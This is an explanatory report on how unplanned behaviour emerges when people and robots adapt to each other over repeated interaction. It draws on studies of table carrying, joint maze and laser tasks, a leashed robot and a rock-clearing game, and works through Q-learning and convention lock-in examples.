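# Emergent behaviours in human-robot teams: how repeated interaction produces robot behaviour that nobody specified

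## What emergent behaviour means in a human-robot team

Emergent behaviour in a human-robot team is a regular behaviour of the robot, or of the team as a whole, that nobody specified and that depends on how the partners respond to one another. It may help or harm the team. For example, *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a simulated self-driving car was programmed to make human drivers slow down and give way. At first the drivers often did. Over 36 encounters, they increasingly drove past the car or kept out of its way, but its software, which did not learn during the study, kept predicting that they would respond as before. Nobody specified the resulting pattern, in which drivers had learned to discount the car while it kept trying to influence them in the same way.

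### The feedback loop

Suppose the car could also learn. It cuts in ahead of a driver, the driver brakes, and the car records the manoeuvre as a success, so it cuts in more often. People who meet the car repeatedly come to expect this, and some of them accelerate to close the gap, a response the car has not encountered before. As it learns from these encounters, the car may become more hesitant or bolder, and the drivers adjust again to the change. Someone who knew only the car's code, or only the drivers' initial habits, could not predict how the car and the drivers would eventually behave.

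An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. An engineer can write a policy by hand or fit it to data or experience, in which case it is a learned component. In reinforcement learning, one way of fitting a policy, the agent tries actions and gradually favours those that bring the most reward over time. Reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Sagheb and colleagues' car did not learn, but it chose its actions by reward. At each moment, its reward was minus the speed of the human's car, with a further minus 10 if the two collided. The formula does not mention cutting in, but cutting in scores well against a driver who brakes.

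An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it counts reward. Sagheb and colleagues describe a relationship of N encounters lasting T time steps each, or H = N × T steps in all, but their car planned each encounter as a separate game. It therefore ignored how cutting in today would affect the driver's behaviour tomorrow. Many learning agents set the horizon with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the value of a reward k steps away by γ^k. A reward fifty steps away keeps about half of one per cent of its value with γ = 0.9 and about 60 per cent with γ = 0.99. The choice of γ can therefore determine whether a robot takes any account of how its partner is changing.

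About the simplest learning partner one could build appears in *Becoming Team Members* (2021) by van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx. Twenty-four people each spent a single session, eight rounds long, with a virtual robot in a computer game, clearing rocks away from an earthquake victim. The game had four phases, and in each phase the robot chose one of three prewritten routines, such as picking up every rock or breaking the large ones. It kept a table with a value Q for every pairing of phase and routine. The textbook rule for updating such a table is

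Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the situation the agent reached. The term in brackets is the difference between what the action turned out to be worth and the value predicted in the table. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference each update corrects.

A robot that always took the best-looking action might never find a better one, so learning agents also need to explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best. Van Zoelen and colleagues made their robot explore by starting every entry in its table at zero and scaling the reward so that the total was always negative. The reward depended on the time taken and on extra harm to the victim. An untried routine therefore always looked better than a tried one, and the robot went through all three in the first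 three rounds, before the values in its table began to guide its choice.

### Why a changing partner is hard to learn about

The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that the world stays the same while the agent learns about it. The same action in the same situation has to lead to the same spread of outcomes next week as it does today. When a person takes part, that spread has a person inside it:

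P(s′ | s, a_R) = Σ π_H(a_H | s) · P(s′ | s, a_R, a_H)

In words, the chance that robot action a_R leads from s to s′ is an average over everything the human might do (a_H), weighted by how likely the human is to do it (π_H). The last term depends on physics and road layout, which stay fixed. But when the human's policy π_H changes, the left-hand side changes too, and the robot's sensors may not show that anything is different. A partner whose behaviour changes while the other is still learning about it is called a non-stationary partner.

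In practice, the robot lags behind changes in people's behaviour. Suppose a car has learned that drivers yield nine times in ten, and that it corrects this estimate by a tenth of the error after each encounter. If every driver now stops yielding, the car's estimate is still 31 per cent after ten encounters. A larger correction would catch up faster, but then one absent-minded driver would shift the estimate too far. Engineers face this trade-off with any quantity that drifts, including the weather. With people, however, the robot's own actions cause part of the drift, so when the robot corrects itself, it also sets off the next change.

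In theory, the rules would be fixed again if the robot could observe everything that shapes the person's behaviour, including their history together, and treat it all as part of the situation. Sagheb and colleagues write the human's policy this way, as a function of all past states and actions. But a robot never sees most of the ways that history has changed the person, so it has to guess. Many systems do not attempt this. *SIL* (2025), a paper on robots that take instructions in ordinary language, describes the usual approach in that area as one where only the robot adapts, to a static model of the human.

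### Where the change is kept

A pattern can last from one encounter to the next only if something stores it. It can be stored in the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that training adjusts. *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a physical robot that, in each of four sessions, learned three movements from scratch while a person interacted with it. At least one of the three was missing from the robot's recent observations for an average of 42.5 per cent of the interaction, but the network retained them, and by the end the robot could produce all three unaided.

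A robot can also adapt without changing its weights, by keeping a memory or model of each user. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a review of 50 works on AI systems that work with people, illustrates this with an imagined factory aisle. An operator who keeps waving a robot aside at the handover point is expressing a preference about pacing, which the system can store between shifts. Meanwhile, the operators learn where the robots give way and come to rely on it. Inspecting the robot would not reveal this second change, because it is entirely in the operators' habits.

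The data a company uses to build the next version of its software come from people who have already adapted to the present version. If the company trains a new car on recordings of drivers who have learned to overtake the old one, overtaking will appear in the data as ordinary driving. Moghaddam and Alipour found that the works they reviewed rarely specify how anyone checks, activates or withdraws such updates.

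A robot with fixed software can therefore take part in emergent behaviour, as the car in the opening case did. Its behaviour can change even when its policy does not, because the policy responds to situations and people can change which situations arise. For example, a hospital delivery robot might always stop when someone comes within a metre. If the staff learn this and step in front of it whenever they are in a hurry, the robot will spend much of its day standing in corridors, even though its code has not changed.

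### Co-adaptation, co-learning and co-evolution

Researchers have several terms for change in both the human and the robot, and use them inconsistently. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, found that researchers used "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, and that "co" sometimes meant "collaborative" and sometimes "mutual". In about 6 per cent of the papers they classified, only one side adapted. Van Zoelen and colleagues proposed distinguishing three terms by how long the change takes, whether it lasts and whether anyone intends it.

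| | Timespan | Persistence | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-adaptation | Seconds to hours | Need not last, and probably does not carry over to other contexts | Follows from interaction and from an implicit or explicit drive to do better |
| Co-learning | Hours to weeks | Lasts, and may carry over to other contexts | Learning is an explicit goal |
| Co-evolution | Weeks to years | May last a while, but tends to go on changing | Follows from interaction, perhaps with an implicit drive to do better |

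The timespans meet at the edges, so a change that takes a few hours has to be classified using the other two columns. In *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors*, a companion study with a physical robot on a leash, van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2021) stress that co-adaptation is often not deliberate and that the partners may be unaware of it. They describe co-learning as co-adaptation plus a stage in which the partners communicate about what they have learned, which is supposed to make it last.

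Most of the evidence either belongs in the top row or does not qualify for it. The rock-clearing game was motivated by an interest in co-learning, but the researchers described it as a study of co-adaptation. Of the 50 works Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, 23 used designs in which nobody adapted and seven showed adaptation on both sides. Only eleven followed people beyond a single episode, and a study that lasts an afternoon cannot detect a habit that takes a month to form. The sample covers AI systems generally and is not presented as exhaustive, so the proportions are a rough guide for robots.

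### The dispute over "emergent"

One group of researchers treats surprise as central to emergence. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) gives a three-part test. A designer builds a system by describing local interactions between its components; an observer who fully knows that design describes what the running system does overall; and the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to that observer. The paper contrasts a mail cart that follows a painted line, where any surprise means the engineer made a mistake, with an imagined cleaning robot whose controller was produced by simulated evolution. The robot picks up 72 per cent of the rubbish on an office floor, and its designer cannot fully explain how.

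Researchers who write about large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, tend to use "emergent" in a similar way. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) found that they call an ability emergent when it appears suddenly as models grow, or when nobody trained for it. In one much-cited example, accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8 per cent in a model with 13 billion parameters to 80 per cent in one with 175 billion. Krakauer and colleagues object that complexity science does not define emergence by suddenness or surprise. At a minimum, a system has to organise itself so that a new, shorter description predicts what it will do, just as one can forecast the flow of water without tracking its molecules.

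Other definitions emphasise interaction. The systems-engineering reference article *Emergence*, by Adcock, Jackson and colleagues, treats emergent behaviour as a consequence of the relations between a system's elements. By that definition, even the controlled flight of an aircraft is emergent, although its engineers planned it fully. The article notes that some practitioners use the word only for unexpected properties. Roboticists have tended to combine the two ideas. The description of *Emergent Behaviors in Human-Robot Systems*, a 2020 workshop at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS), says such behaviours form through "repeated long-term interactions" and also calls them "complex and/or unexpected".

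Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, think a better definition cannot settle the disagreement, because whether something counts as emergent depends on what the observer sees and already knows. This seems right about surprise, and it is a good reason not to define emergence by it. If we did, a behaviour would stop being emergent once somebody explained it, and two engineers with different experience could disagree about the same robot without either being wrong. Vega and Nowzari also report the opposing view that the phenomenon would occur regardless of what anyone knew, and that a result may be surprising without being anything new with respect to the parts.

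This report uses "emergent" in the second sense, with one restriction. The behaviour must depend on the coupling between the partners, so that it would vanish or change if one could no longer respond to the other, and it must be behaviour that nobody specified. Surprise is neither necessary nor sufficient. An experimenter can test whether the behaviour depends on the coupling by interfering with the link between the partners. Whether anyone specified the behaviour is harder to judge, because a reward specifies an outcome but leaves the means open. The car's reward specified that drivers yield early, so their yielding counts as designed, even though no programmer wrote the manoeuvres that produced it.

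The cleaning robot does not meet this standard, however much it surprises its maker, because litter does not adapt. Neither does a robot that the Laboratorio di Robotica Autonoma describes, whose few simple control rules make it avoid walls and stay near cylinders. Its behaviour arises from interaction with its surroundings, but they do not adapt to the robot.

Effects of the task are easy to mistake for emergent behaviour. In the rock-clearing game, the human could lift only small rocks, while the robot could lift or break large ones, so almost any pair would have left the large rocks to the robot. A fault is usually easier to recognise, since a gripper with a worn motor drops cups no matter who is standing there. But if people start holding a hand under the cup, and the robot learns to let go early because of this, the early release is emergent even though it began with a fault.

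Designed features can be the most misleading, because they can look like a developing relationship. In the rock-clearing game, people's ratings of how fluently they worked with the robot fell after the first round and recovered in the fourth, as they might if the team had struggled and then adapted. Van Zoelen and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to their exploration method, which made the robot use its two most confusing routines in the second and third rounds.

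## How a person and a robot settle into a routine neither chose

In the rock-clearing game, the partners' different strengths left almost no choice about who took the large rocks. Many shared tasks leave more choice. Two people carrying a sofa through a door can turn it clockwise or anticlockwise, as long as both turn it the same way. The direction they settle on is a convention. It is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and each partner keeps to it because they expect the other to. Game theorists call each workable way an equilibrium, because neither partner can do better by changing alone.

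Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that most real problems have several equilibria, even when the person and the robot have the same goal. Unless the partners can signal to each other, nobody can know which equilibrium they will choose. Chance events in the first few rounds may then decide the outcome, and the partners can end up with a worse one.

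### How a poor routine locks in

Here is an invented example. A person and a robot do the same job again and again, and they can do it by routine A or routine B. If both follow A, the job pays 1.0. If both follow B, it pays 0.8. If they follow different routines, it pays nothing. The robot keeps a value for each routine, both starting at 0, and after each round it updates the value of the routine it has just used:

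Q ← Q + 0.5 (payoff − Q)

The robot always picks the routine with the higher value, or chooses at random if the values are equal. Its update rule is the same as the rock-clearing robot's, but with only one situation and no future to consider.

Suppose both partners happen to start with B. The robot's value for B climbs to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, approaching 0.8, while its value for A stays at 0 because it has never tried A. Then the person realises that A would be better and insists on it. The robot keeps choosing B, so they get no reward and its value for B halves each round. After ten such rounds that value is below 0.001, but it never falls to 0, so the robot never switches to A. The person has to go back to B to get any reward. Their early history has locked the pair into B, even though both would do better with A.

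A single round in which both partners try A is enough to change this. The table compares the two histories, which differ only in round 4, when something makes the robot try A in the same round as the person.

| Round | Without a joint trial: person, robot | Value of A, value of B | With a joint trial: person, robot | Value of A, value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, B | 0, 0.4 | B, B | 0, 0.4 |
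| 2 | B, B | 0, 0.6 | B, B | 0, 0.6 |
| 3 | B, B | 0, 0.7 | B, B | 0, 0.7 |
| 4 | A, B | 0, 0.35 | A, A | 0.5, 0.7 |
| 5 | A, B | 0, 0.175 | A, B | 0.5, 0.35 |
| 6 | A, B | 0, 0.0875 | A, A | 0.75, 0.35 |

The joint trial does not change the robot's preference straight away, since B's 0.7 is still more than A's 0.5. But the person's insistence can now change it. One mismatch lowers B to 0.35, below A, and from then on the robot chooses A.

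Both partners have to try A in the same round, though. If the robot tries A while the person is doing B, the payoff is 0 and the value of A doesn't change. If each partner independently tries A in one round out of ten, they both try it in only one round out of a hundred. The robot's exploration is therefore much more useful while the person keeps choosing A.

The starting values matter too. Suppose the robot began with both values at 1.0, the highest reward either routine can give. After one round of B together, the value of B would be 0.9, so the robot would try A next. If the person stayed with B, the trial would fail and the value of A would drop to 0.5. Another round of B together would bring the value of B to 0.85. If the person then insisted on A for one round, the value of B would fall to 0.425, below A's 0.5, and the robot would switch to A. High starting values also led the rock-clearing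 robot to explore.

None of these robots stores anything about its partner. A payoff of 0 counts equally against A whether A is a bad routine or the person happened to be doing B. To tell the two cases apart, a robot needs some model of how its partner chooses between routines.

### A model of when people switch

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) develops such a model for a task much like the sofa example. A person and a robot carry a table out of a room, and they can rotate it so that the robot faces either the door or away from it. Facing the door is better because the robot's forward sensor then has a clear view of the exit, but the person does not know about the sensor and may prefer the robot to face away. If they try to turn the table in opposite directions, it does not move.

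Nikolaidis and colleagues' bounded-memory adaptation model assumes that the person always follows one of a few modes, or complete ways of doing the task, such as turning the table clockwise until it fits. It also assumes that the person can see which mode the robot is following. When the two modes differ, the person switches to the robot's mode at the next step with probability α, called the person's adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own. Adaptability ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who always switches at the next step.

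In this model, the person considers only the last k steps, and a partner's mode is whichever one that partner followed most often in those steps. This simplification is plausible because people in a fast-moving task probably do not reason about its whole history. It also keeps the robot's computation manageable. With two modes and two partners, each extra step of memory multiplies the number of possible histories by four, so three steps give 64 histories and ten give more than a million.

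The robot has to estimate α during the task. In the experiments, α could be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the robot began by treating all five as equally likely. If the person sticks to their own mode during a disagreement, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Ignoring a small allowance for random actions, one refusal lowers the average estimate from 0.5 to 0.25, and a second lowers it to about 0.17. The robot starts by turning the table the better way and gives in once it is confident enough that the person will not. The researchers compute the robot's policy in advance, and only its estimate of α changes during the task.

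Researchers tested the robot online with 69 people, who clicked buttons and watched video clips of a simulated table. To make the worse rotation attractive, they told people the table was already tilted that way, and they excluded anyone who still preferred the robot's choice. By the final round, 57 per cent of the people who worked with this robot had switched to the better rotation, compared with 26 per cent of those whose robot was trained by swapping roles with the person, a method that teaches the robot what the person prefers.

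A third robot never gave way. Everyone who worked with it ended up with the better rotation, since otherwise the table would not move, but they rated it less trustworthy than the robot that estimated α. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016), an earlier report of the same experiment, quotes one participant who called the third robot "stubborn".

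The choice of k also mattered. In a pilot with 30 people and k set to 1, the partners got stuck in 23 per cent of cases, like two pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side. The person and the robot first turn the table in opposite directions, then both give way at once and still disagree. When the person returns to their original direction, the robot, with its one-step memory, compares this only with the previous step, when it was turning that way itself. It therefore counts the person as having followed it, raises its estimate of α, and goes back to its own preferred direction. With k = 3, the history still includes the person's first choice, and the robot gives way. Nobody specified the back-and-forth that occurred with k = 1. It arose from an error in the robot's model of the person, combined with the person's attempts to accommodate the robot.

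*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) applied the model to a physical robot arm that 51 people steered with a joystick. Each person chose which of two bottles the arm should pick up first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better goal. The arm's reward was 11 for the better bottle and 10 for the person's choice, minus 0.32 for each step in which it appeared to be heading for a different bottle from the person. After about three steps, the penalty for opposing someone who would never switch outweighed the extra point for the better bottle.

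By the last of three trials, 9 of the 16 people who used this arm were guiding it to the bottle they had not originally chosen. When the arm only helped people reach the bottle they wanted, 15 of 17 kept to their first choice throughout. People also trusted the adaptive arm more than one that always went for the better bottle. That comparison is imperfect because the researchers had warned only the users of the more accommodating arms that the robot had "a mind of its own".

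Pushing the other way is a slow and ambiguous way to propose a change of routine. In another online study, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, let the table-carrying robot speak. When it could say "Let's rotate the table clockwise", every participant switched to the better rotation, compared with 60 per cent when it could only push. It worked much less well for the robot to say that it thought it knew the best way, because many people doubted this. In the invented example, a command solves the problem of joint trials because it can get both partners to try A in the same round.

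### What people carried into the next task

In the model, α is a fixed trait, so a person who holds out today should be just as likely to hold out tomorrow. Nikolaidis and colleagues expected instead that people who had seen the robot give way would trust it more and so be more willing to follow it. They asked 43 people to do two sets of table-carrying trials, and reset the robot's estimate of α in between so that it would try to persuade everyone again.

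Trust rose among the people who had held out, but only 13 per cent of them switched in the second set. Everyone who had switched in the first set stayed with the robot's choice. The people who had held out also became more confident that they could do the task. Nikolaidis and colleagues think this is why most of them did not switch, since their own way had worked and they expected it to work again. Like the robot in the invented example, they had a better option but no reason to try it.

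Another experiment tested whether such habits carry over to a different task. In an online corridor game, a person and a robot start on the same side and have to end up on opposite sides. Of the 65 people who played only this game, 48 per cent changed sides for the robot. Another 58 people carried the table before playing it. Of those who had held out over the table, 79 per cent held out again in the corridor, while those who had given way split evenly. One person explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

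Some people may be stubborn in any task, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to see the robot give way. The effect was also weak, with behaviour in the first task accounting for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the second. But participants described their willingness to adapt as depending on what the robot had done before, which fits poorly with a fixed α. The designers had made the robot give way to keep people's trust, and some participants seem to have learned from this that holding out works. A model with three steps of memory cannot represent a lesson that someone brings from an earlier task.

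### Learning a physical task from scratch

The robots in those experiments started with a list of possible routines. When a robot learns a physical task by reinforcement, the person and robot have to discover a workable routine before they can settle into it.

In *Human-Robot Collaboration via Deep Reinforcement Learning of Real-World Interactions*, Tjomsland and colleagues (2019) built a robot that learned to work with a person to move a ball on a tilting tray. It used soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs relatively few trials. The robot learned the task from 30 minutes of real interaction, without prior training in simulation.

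Shafti and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar set-up. The person tilted the tray about one axis and the robot about the other, so neither could solve the maze alone. Seven people each played 80 trials with a learning agent that already had a little training. Some pairs ended with high scores, and others seemed to have learned almost nothing.

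The researchers then stopped the agents from learning and tested people with their own agents and with agents that other people had trained. People from unsuccessful pairs did better with an expert agent, or with one that a successful person had trained. Much of the failure must therefore have come from what their own agents had learned. This would be hard to see from watching only the original pairs, because a poor agent makes its human partner look poor too.

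The experiment is too small to show how much a successful pair loses when it splits up. *Partner familiarity enhances performance in a manual precision task* (2025) reports that pairs of people do better at close physical work when they are familiar with each other, which fits the idea that people learn to predict a partner's movements through repeated interaction. Shafti and colleagues treated each trained agent as a record of how its human partner played, and used the similarity between agents to study how well people did with an unfamiliar one. A robot trained by one person may therefore work well with people who have a similar style, but less smoothly with others.

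In *Enhancing Team Performance with Transfer Learning During Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Learning*, Tsitos and Dagioglou (2022) tested whether transferring knowledge from an expert would speed up this kind of learning. A person and a learning agent jointly steered a physical robot arm so that a laser dot slowed down on a target in the middle of a small square. The person controlled acceleration along one axis with a keyboard, and the agent controlled it along the other. Each game lasted up to 30 seconds. The agent received a reward of minus 1 for every time step and plus 10 for reaching the target, so every failed game earned the same total reward. Until a pair first succeeded, the agent could not tell from the reward which actions were better.

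Seventeen people each played 150 games. Eight played with an agent that took some of its actions from the policy of an expert agent, which one of the researchers had trained. The share was about 70 per cent in the first training game and gradually fell after that. By the end, these pairs won nearly all of their ten test games, while pairs whose agent learned from scratch won fewer than two on average. The games took 33.7 minutes in total with the expert's help and 73.1 minutes without it.

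One of the pairs that started from scratch did far better than the rest. It happened to hit the target three times in the first batch of training games, while the agent was still choosing actions at random. By the fourth batch it had won 25 games out of 40, while the next best pair in the group had won five. Tsitos and Dagioglou excluded this pair as an outlier, which makes sense when comparing two training methods, but it is perhaps the most interesting pair in the study for understanding how routines form. It is only a single case, but a test with an expert human had a similar result. When a researcher with about ten hours of practice played with an agent that started from scratch, the two soon won every test game. All of these pairs used the same learning software, and they differed mainly in whether their early games contained successes for it to learn from.

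Without such successes, the agent could settle into a useless behaviour. In one pair, it learned to push the dot towards the left of the square. The researchers could not have relied on participants to report the problem, because both groups felt their own performance had improved. Their ratings did not differ significantly, even though one group was still losing most of its games. Tsitos and Dagioglou suggest that participants noticed their growing control of the keyboard.

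Borrowing an expert's policy avoids a bad start by giving each new pair a routine that worked for someone else. This probably does little harm in the laser task, where pressing one of three keys leaves hardly any room for personal style. Tsitos and Dagioglou warn that in a task with continuous movement, such as tilting a tray, a robot that starts from another person's routine may fit a new partner's skills less well.

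### Varying the work in the early rounds

Another way to avoid early lock-in is to make the team try different arrangements before it settles on one. Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah (2026), in *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming*, do this with a planning system called RAPIDDS. Before each round, it draws up a schedule that says which partner does which task and in what order, and it chooses how the robot will move. Afterwards it updates its estimates of how long the person takes over each task and where they tend to move while doing it. The system looks for the plan with the lowest total of three costs:

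total cost = z_t + γ z_s + λ z_d

Here z_t is the time the team needs to finish everything, z_s is a penalty for bringing the robot close to the person, and z_d is a penalty for schedules that do not vary who does what. The weights γ and λ set how much the two penalties count. A high λ in the early rounds makes the system give the person tasks that do not currently look best for them, so that it can learn how the person does those tasks.

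In the invented example, a robot that explored alone usually learned nothing, because its partner was still following the old routine. A schedule assigns work to both partners at once, so if the person goes along with it, the two try each new arrangement together.

Cuellar and colleagues first tested RAPIDDS in a simulated fetching game with four kinds of scripted partner, which were fast or slow and took either a middle or an outside path. Each run lasted 16 rounds, with the weight λ set to 15 for the first eight and 0 for the rest. With three of the four partners, the full system's plans scored better than those of a version that learned only about movement. With two of the four, they scored better than those of a version that learned only about timing. In the remaining cases the full system did about as well.

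They then tested it on a physical robot arm with 32 people. The robot mixed paint while the person unscrewed a vice and secured a workpiece, and either of them could do the final brushing. People who secured the workpiece with their left hand risked getting in the robot's way when it fetched paint from the left tray. The robot had to choose its mixing order before it could see which hand they would use, so it could only avoid them by remembering earlier rounds.

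Each person did seven rounds with each of four versions of the system. The system's learning about movement reduced the penalty for closeness between the first round and the last three, and its learning about timing reduced the penalty for time. Participants preferred the versions that learned about their movements, and agreed less that the robot had got in their way.

These results show that remembering how a particular person works helps. They do not show how much the early variety contributed, because the versions Cuellar and colleagues compared differed in what they learned, and none differed only in how much it varied the schedule. The variety also made plans in the first half of the simulation run worse than they needed to be for all four kinds of partner. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how long the team will last. In the invented example, every mismatched round loses 0.8, while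 moving from B to A gains only 0.2 a round, so the pair needs four rounds of A to make up for each mismatch. A team that will do a job only five times may be better off with B.

People can also change in response to the robot's exploration. RAPIDDS assumes that a person's behaviour stays the same from round to round, and the user study was set up to make this true. Before meeting the robot, participants practised until they were consistent, usually for five to eight rounds, with instructions about which hand to use and how fast to brush. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness and reactions to the robot could change how people behave. Someone still getting used to the job may work differently while the schedule keeps changing, so the robot's early measurements could reflect how that person copes with an unpredictable partner. If the robot then stops exploring and plans around those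 measurements, it may settle into a routine that suits how the person worked in those first rounds but not how they work later.

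## How leading, following and waiting arise during shared work

RAPIDDS schedules each partner's next task. Most shared work has no such schedule, so one partner has to move first and the other has to notice. If the same partner keeps moving first, the pair ends up with a leader and a follower, although nobody assigned the roles.

A very small difference in timing can determine who leads and who follows. Suppose a person and a robot clear a table together every day, and either can pick up the first plate. At the start, the person reaches for it after 1.0 seconds and the robot would reach for it after 1.2. Whoever reaches first learns to wait 10 per cent less the next day, while the other learns to wait 10 per cent longer. After five days, the person reaches out after 0.59 seconds and the robot would wait 1.93. The gap has grown from 0.2 to 1.3 seconds, and a visitor would see a person who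 leads and a robot that follows. If the robot had started at 0.9 seconds, it would have become the leader.

Roles form less easily when the partners disagree about what a pause means. Both may wait when the other hesitates, so that neither picks up the plate, or both may take the hesitation as an invitation to reach for it and collide.

### Leading and following on a leash

In a study by van Zoelen and colleagues, eighteen students each crossed a field four times with a large, heavy robot on a leash, which was the pair's only direct means of communication. Each pair started a crossing with 60 points, lost one point per second until they reached the goal, and gained ten for each virtual object they picked up. Only the robot had the objects' locations, and only the person could judge the route to the goal.

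An experimenter steered the robot by remote control, in full view of the participant, according to fixed rules. The robot did not learn, so any learning was by the human. When the leash was tight, the robot went where the person pulled. When it was slack, the robot followed a preset route or, if it had left that route, went to the nearest remaining object, or to the goal if there were none left.

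These rules determine how the robot responds to a tug, but not who leads over a whole crossing, which varied a great deal from person to person. Judging by the leash alone, six people mostly led in all four rounds. Another six began by leading and followed more as the rounds went on. The remaining six showed four other patterns, and only one of them mostly followed throughout. The people who learned to follow scored better than those who kept leading, though the groups are too small for a firm conclusion. People who led more also tended to find the robot less cooperative, but the correlation was weak.

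People reconsidered their role in response to a sound indicating that the pair had picked up an object, or when the robot tugged at the leash, wandered off the direct route or stood still. Getting close to the goal also prompted them to do so. The researchers identified 34 recurring interactions in the videos and sorted them into four types.

| Type | Interactions | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
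| Stable situation | 10 | A division of roles lasts for a while | The person hurries ahead, dragging the robot along |
| Sudden adaptation | 17 | Roles begin to change within a moment, often after some event | Near the goal, the person pulls the leash and heads for it |
| Gradual adaptation | 5 | Roles shift over a longer period | The robot leads more and more |
| Active negotiation | 2 | Several short changes lead to a new arrangement | The person repeatedly pulls, waits for the robot to go, and follows it |

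Van Zoelen and colleagues then reworded these interactions as more general patterns, so that researchers could use them to describe other tasks. The patterns can be combined into longer sequences. For example, one participant followed the robot until they were near the goal, then wanted to search for more objects and gave the leash several short tugs. The robot had already collected everything, so each time the leash went slack it set off for the goal again. Eventually the participant gave in and followed.

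To an onlooker, the robot would have seemed to insist on its own way, but no rule told it to insist, and its rules made it yield to every pull. The apparent persistence came from the rule for a slack leash combined with the person's habit of letting go between tugs. Someone who kept the leash tight would have found the robot completely compliant. The study is limited because a robot that always gives way cannot compete for the lead. The results show when people hand over the lead, but provide little evidence about what happens when both partners try to lead.

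### Waiting as a signal in the rock-clearing game

In the rock-clearing game, the virtual robot learned during the session, so it too could change how the pair worked together. People played from home over a video call, and van Zoelen and colleagues excluded two of the 24 participants from all analyses because of connection and recording problems. The first five rounds used an easier pile of rocks. The last three added a brown rock that neither partner could lift, and the rescue ended if it fell on the victim.

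The robot could pick up every rock, break rocks, or follow a more passive routine for large ones. Some people noticed that it was more likely to act if they paused for a while. Others found they could get it to pick up or break a particular rock by waiting on top of it. The robot's routines already included these responses, but people had to discover them and work out how to use them.

The researchers went through screen recordings, notes and interviews and listed 52 behaviours. They dropped those that had nothing to do with adaptation, which left 38, and merged these into 23 interaction patterns. Five are stable situations:

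- coordinating actions to make good use of both partners' abilities
- alternating between working and waiting for the robot
- leaving most of the work to the robot
- preventing damage that the robot would otherwise cause
- concentrating on one's own task.

The other 18 are sudden adaptations, such as copying a partner's action, starting work when a partner does, and moving close to a partner to communicate. Some entries describe states of mind, such as feeling alone or being pleased that the robot did as expected. The researchers could learn about these from interviews and from the participants they had asked to think aloud, but a robot watching only the person's movements would have trouble telling many of them apart.

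Van Zoelen and colleagues sorted 21 participants by their behaviour over the whole session to find out whether people's habits affected what the robot learned. Eight did not adapt to the robot. They either concentrated on their own work or watched the robot so closely that they kept changing strategy. Six adapted by balancing waiting and acting. Seven guided the robot by waiting on top of rocks.

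In general, the robots learned to pick up everything in the easier rounds and chose the passive and rock-breaking routines more often once the brown rock appeared. This trend was stronger among robots whose partners balanced waiting and acting than among those whose partners did not adapt. Robots whose partners guided them already favoured those two routines before the brown rock appeared, and near the end they shifted slightly back towards picking up everything. The researchers suggest that learning by one partner supported learning by the other. Once a person knew how to use a routine, the routine worked better, so the robot raised its estimate of the routine's value and chose it more often.

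This feedback loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers did not test the group differences statistically. They had also expected the robot to settle on a particular sequence of routines with most participants, but concluded that it had not. It is unclear how far any of the robots settled. Each robot had very little experience to learn from, with roughly one update per phase in each round. After three rounds of trying each routine once, it had only about five more updates for each phase, three of them on the harder pile.

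Another problem with the grouping is that the robots' choices could have determined who ended up in which group. People were placed in the group that guided the robot partly because they used the passive and rock-breaking routines, and a person whose robot happened to choose those routines more often would have had more chances to learn how to use them. Van Zoelen and colleagues suggest pairing the robot with a simulated, rule-following human, which would help to distinguish between what it learns from the task and what it learns from a particular person.

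Van Zoelen, Veldman-Loopik and colleagues (2024) later tested a similar approach with a physical robot arm in *Enabling Embodied Human-Robot Co-Learning*. Six people practised handing over an object with the arm, which used Q-learning, as the rock-clearing robot had. The researchers looked for five conditions, including whether the partners depended on each other and learned at the same time. Three of the six pairs met all five. The experiment shows that this kind of learning is possible with a physical robot, but six pairs are too few to show how often to expect it.

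Van Zoelen's thesis, *Human-Machine Co-Learning* (2025), which brings these experiments together, concludes that co-adaptation is usually abrupt, with a pair following one strategy for a while until some event makes it switch to another. However, the leash study did record some gradual changes, and the rock-clearing robot could only change by swapping one whole routine for another, so its behaviour was bound to look abrupt. The human participants' behaviour is better evidence for the claim, because some of them changed what they did radically even within a single round.

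### Simulated agents that learned to wait, lead and probe

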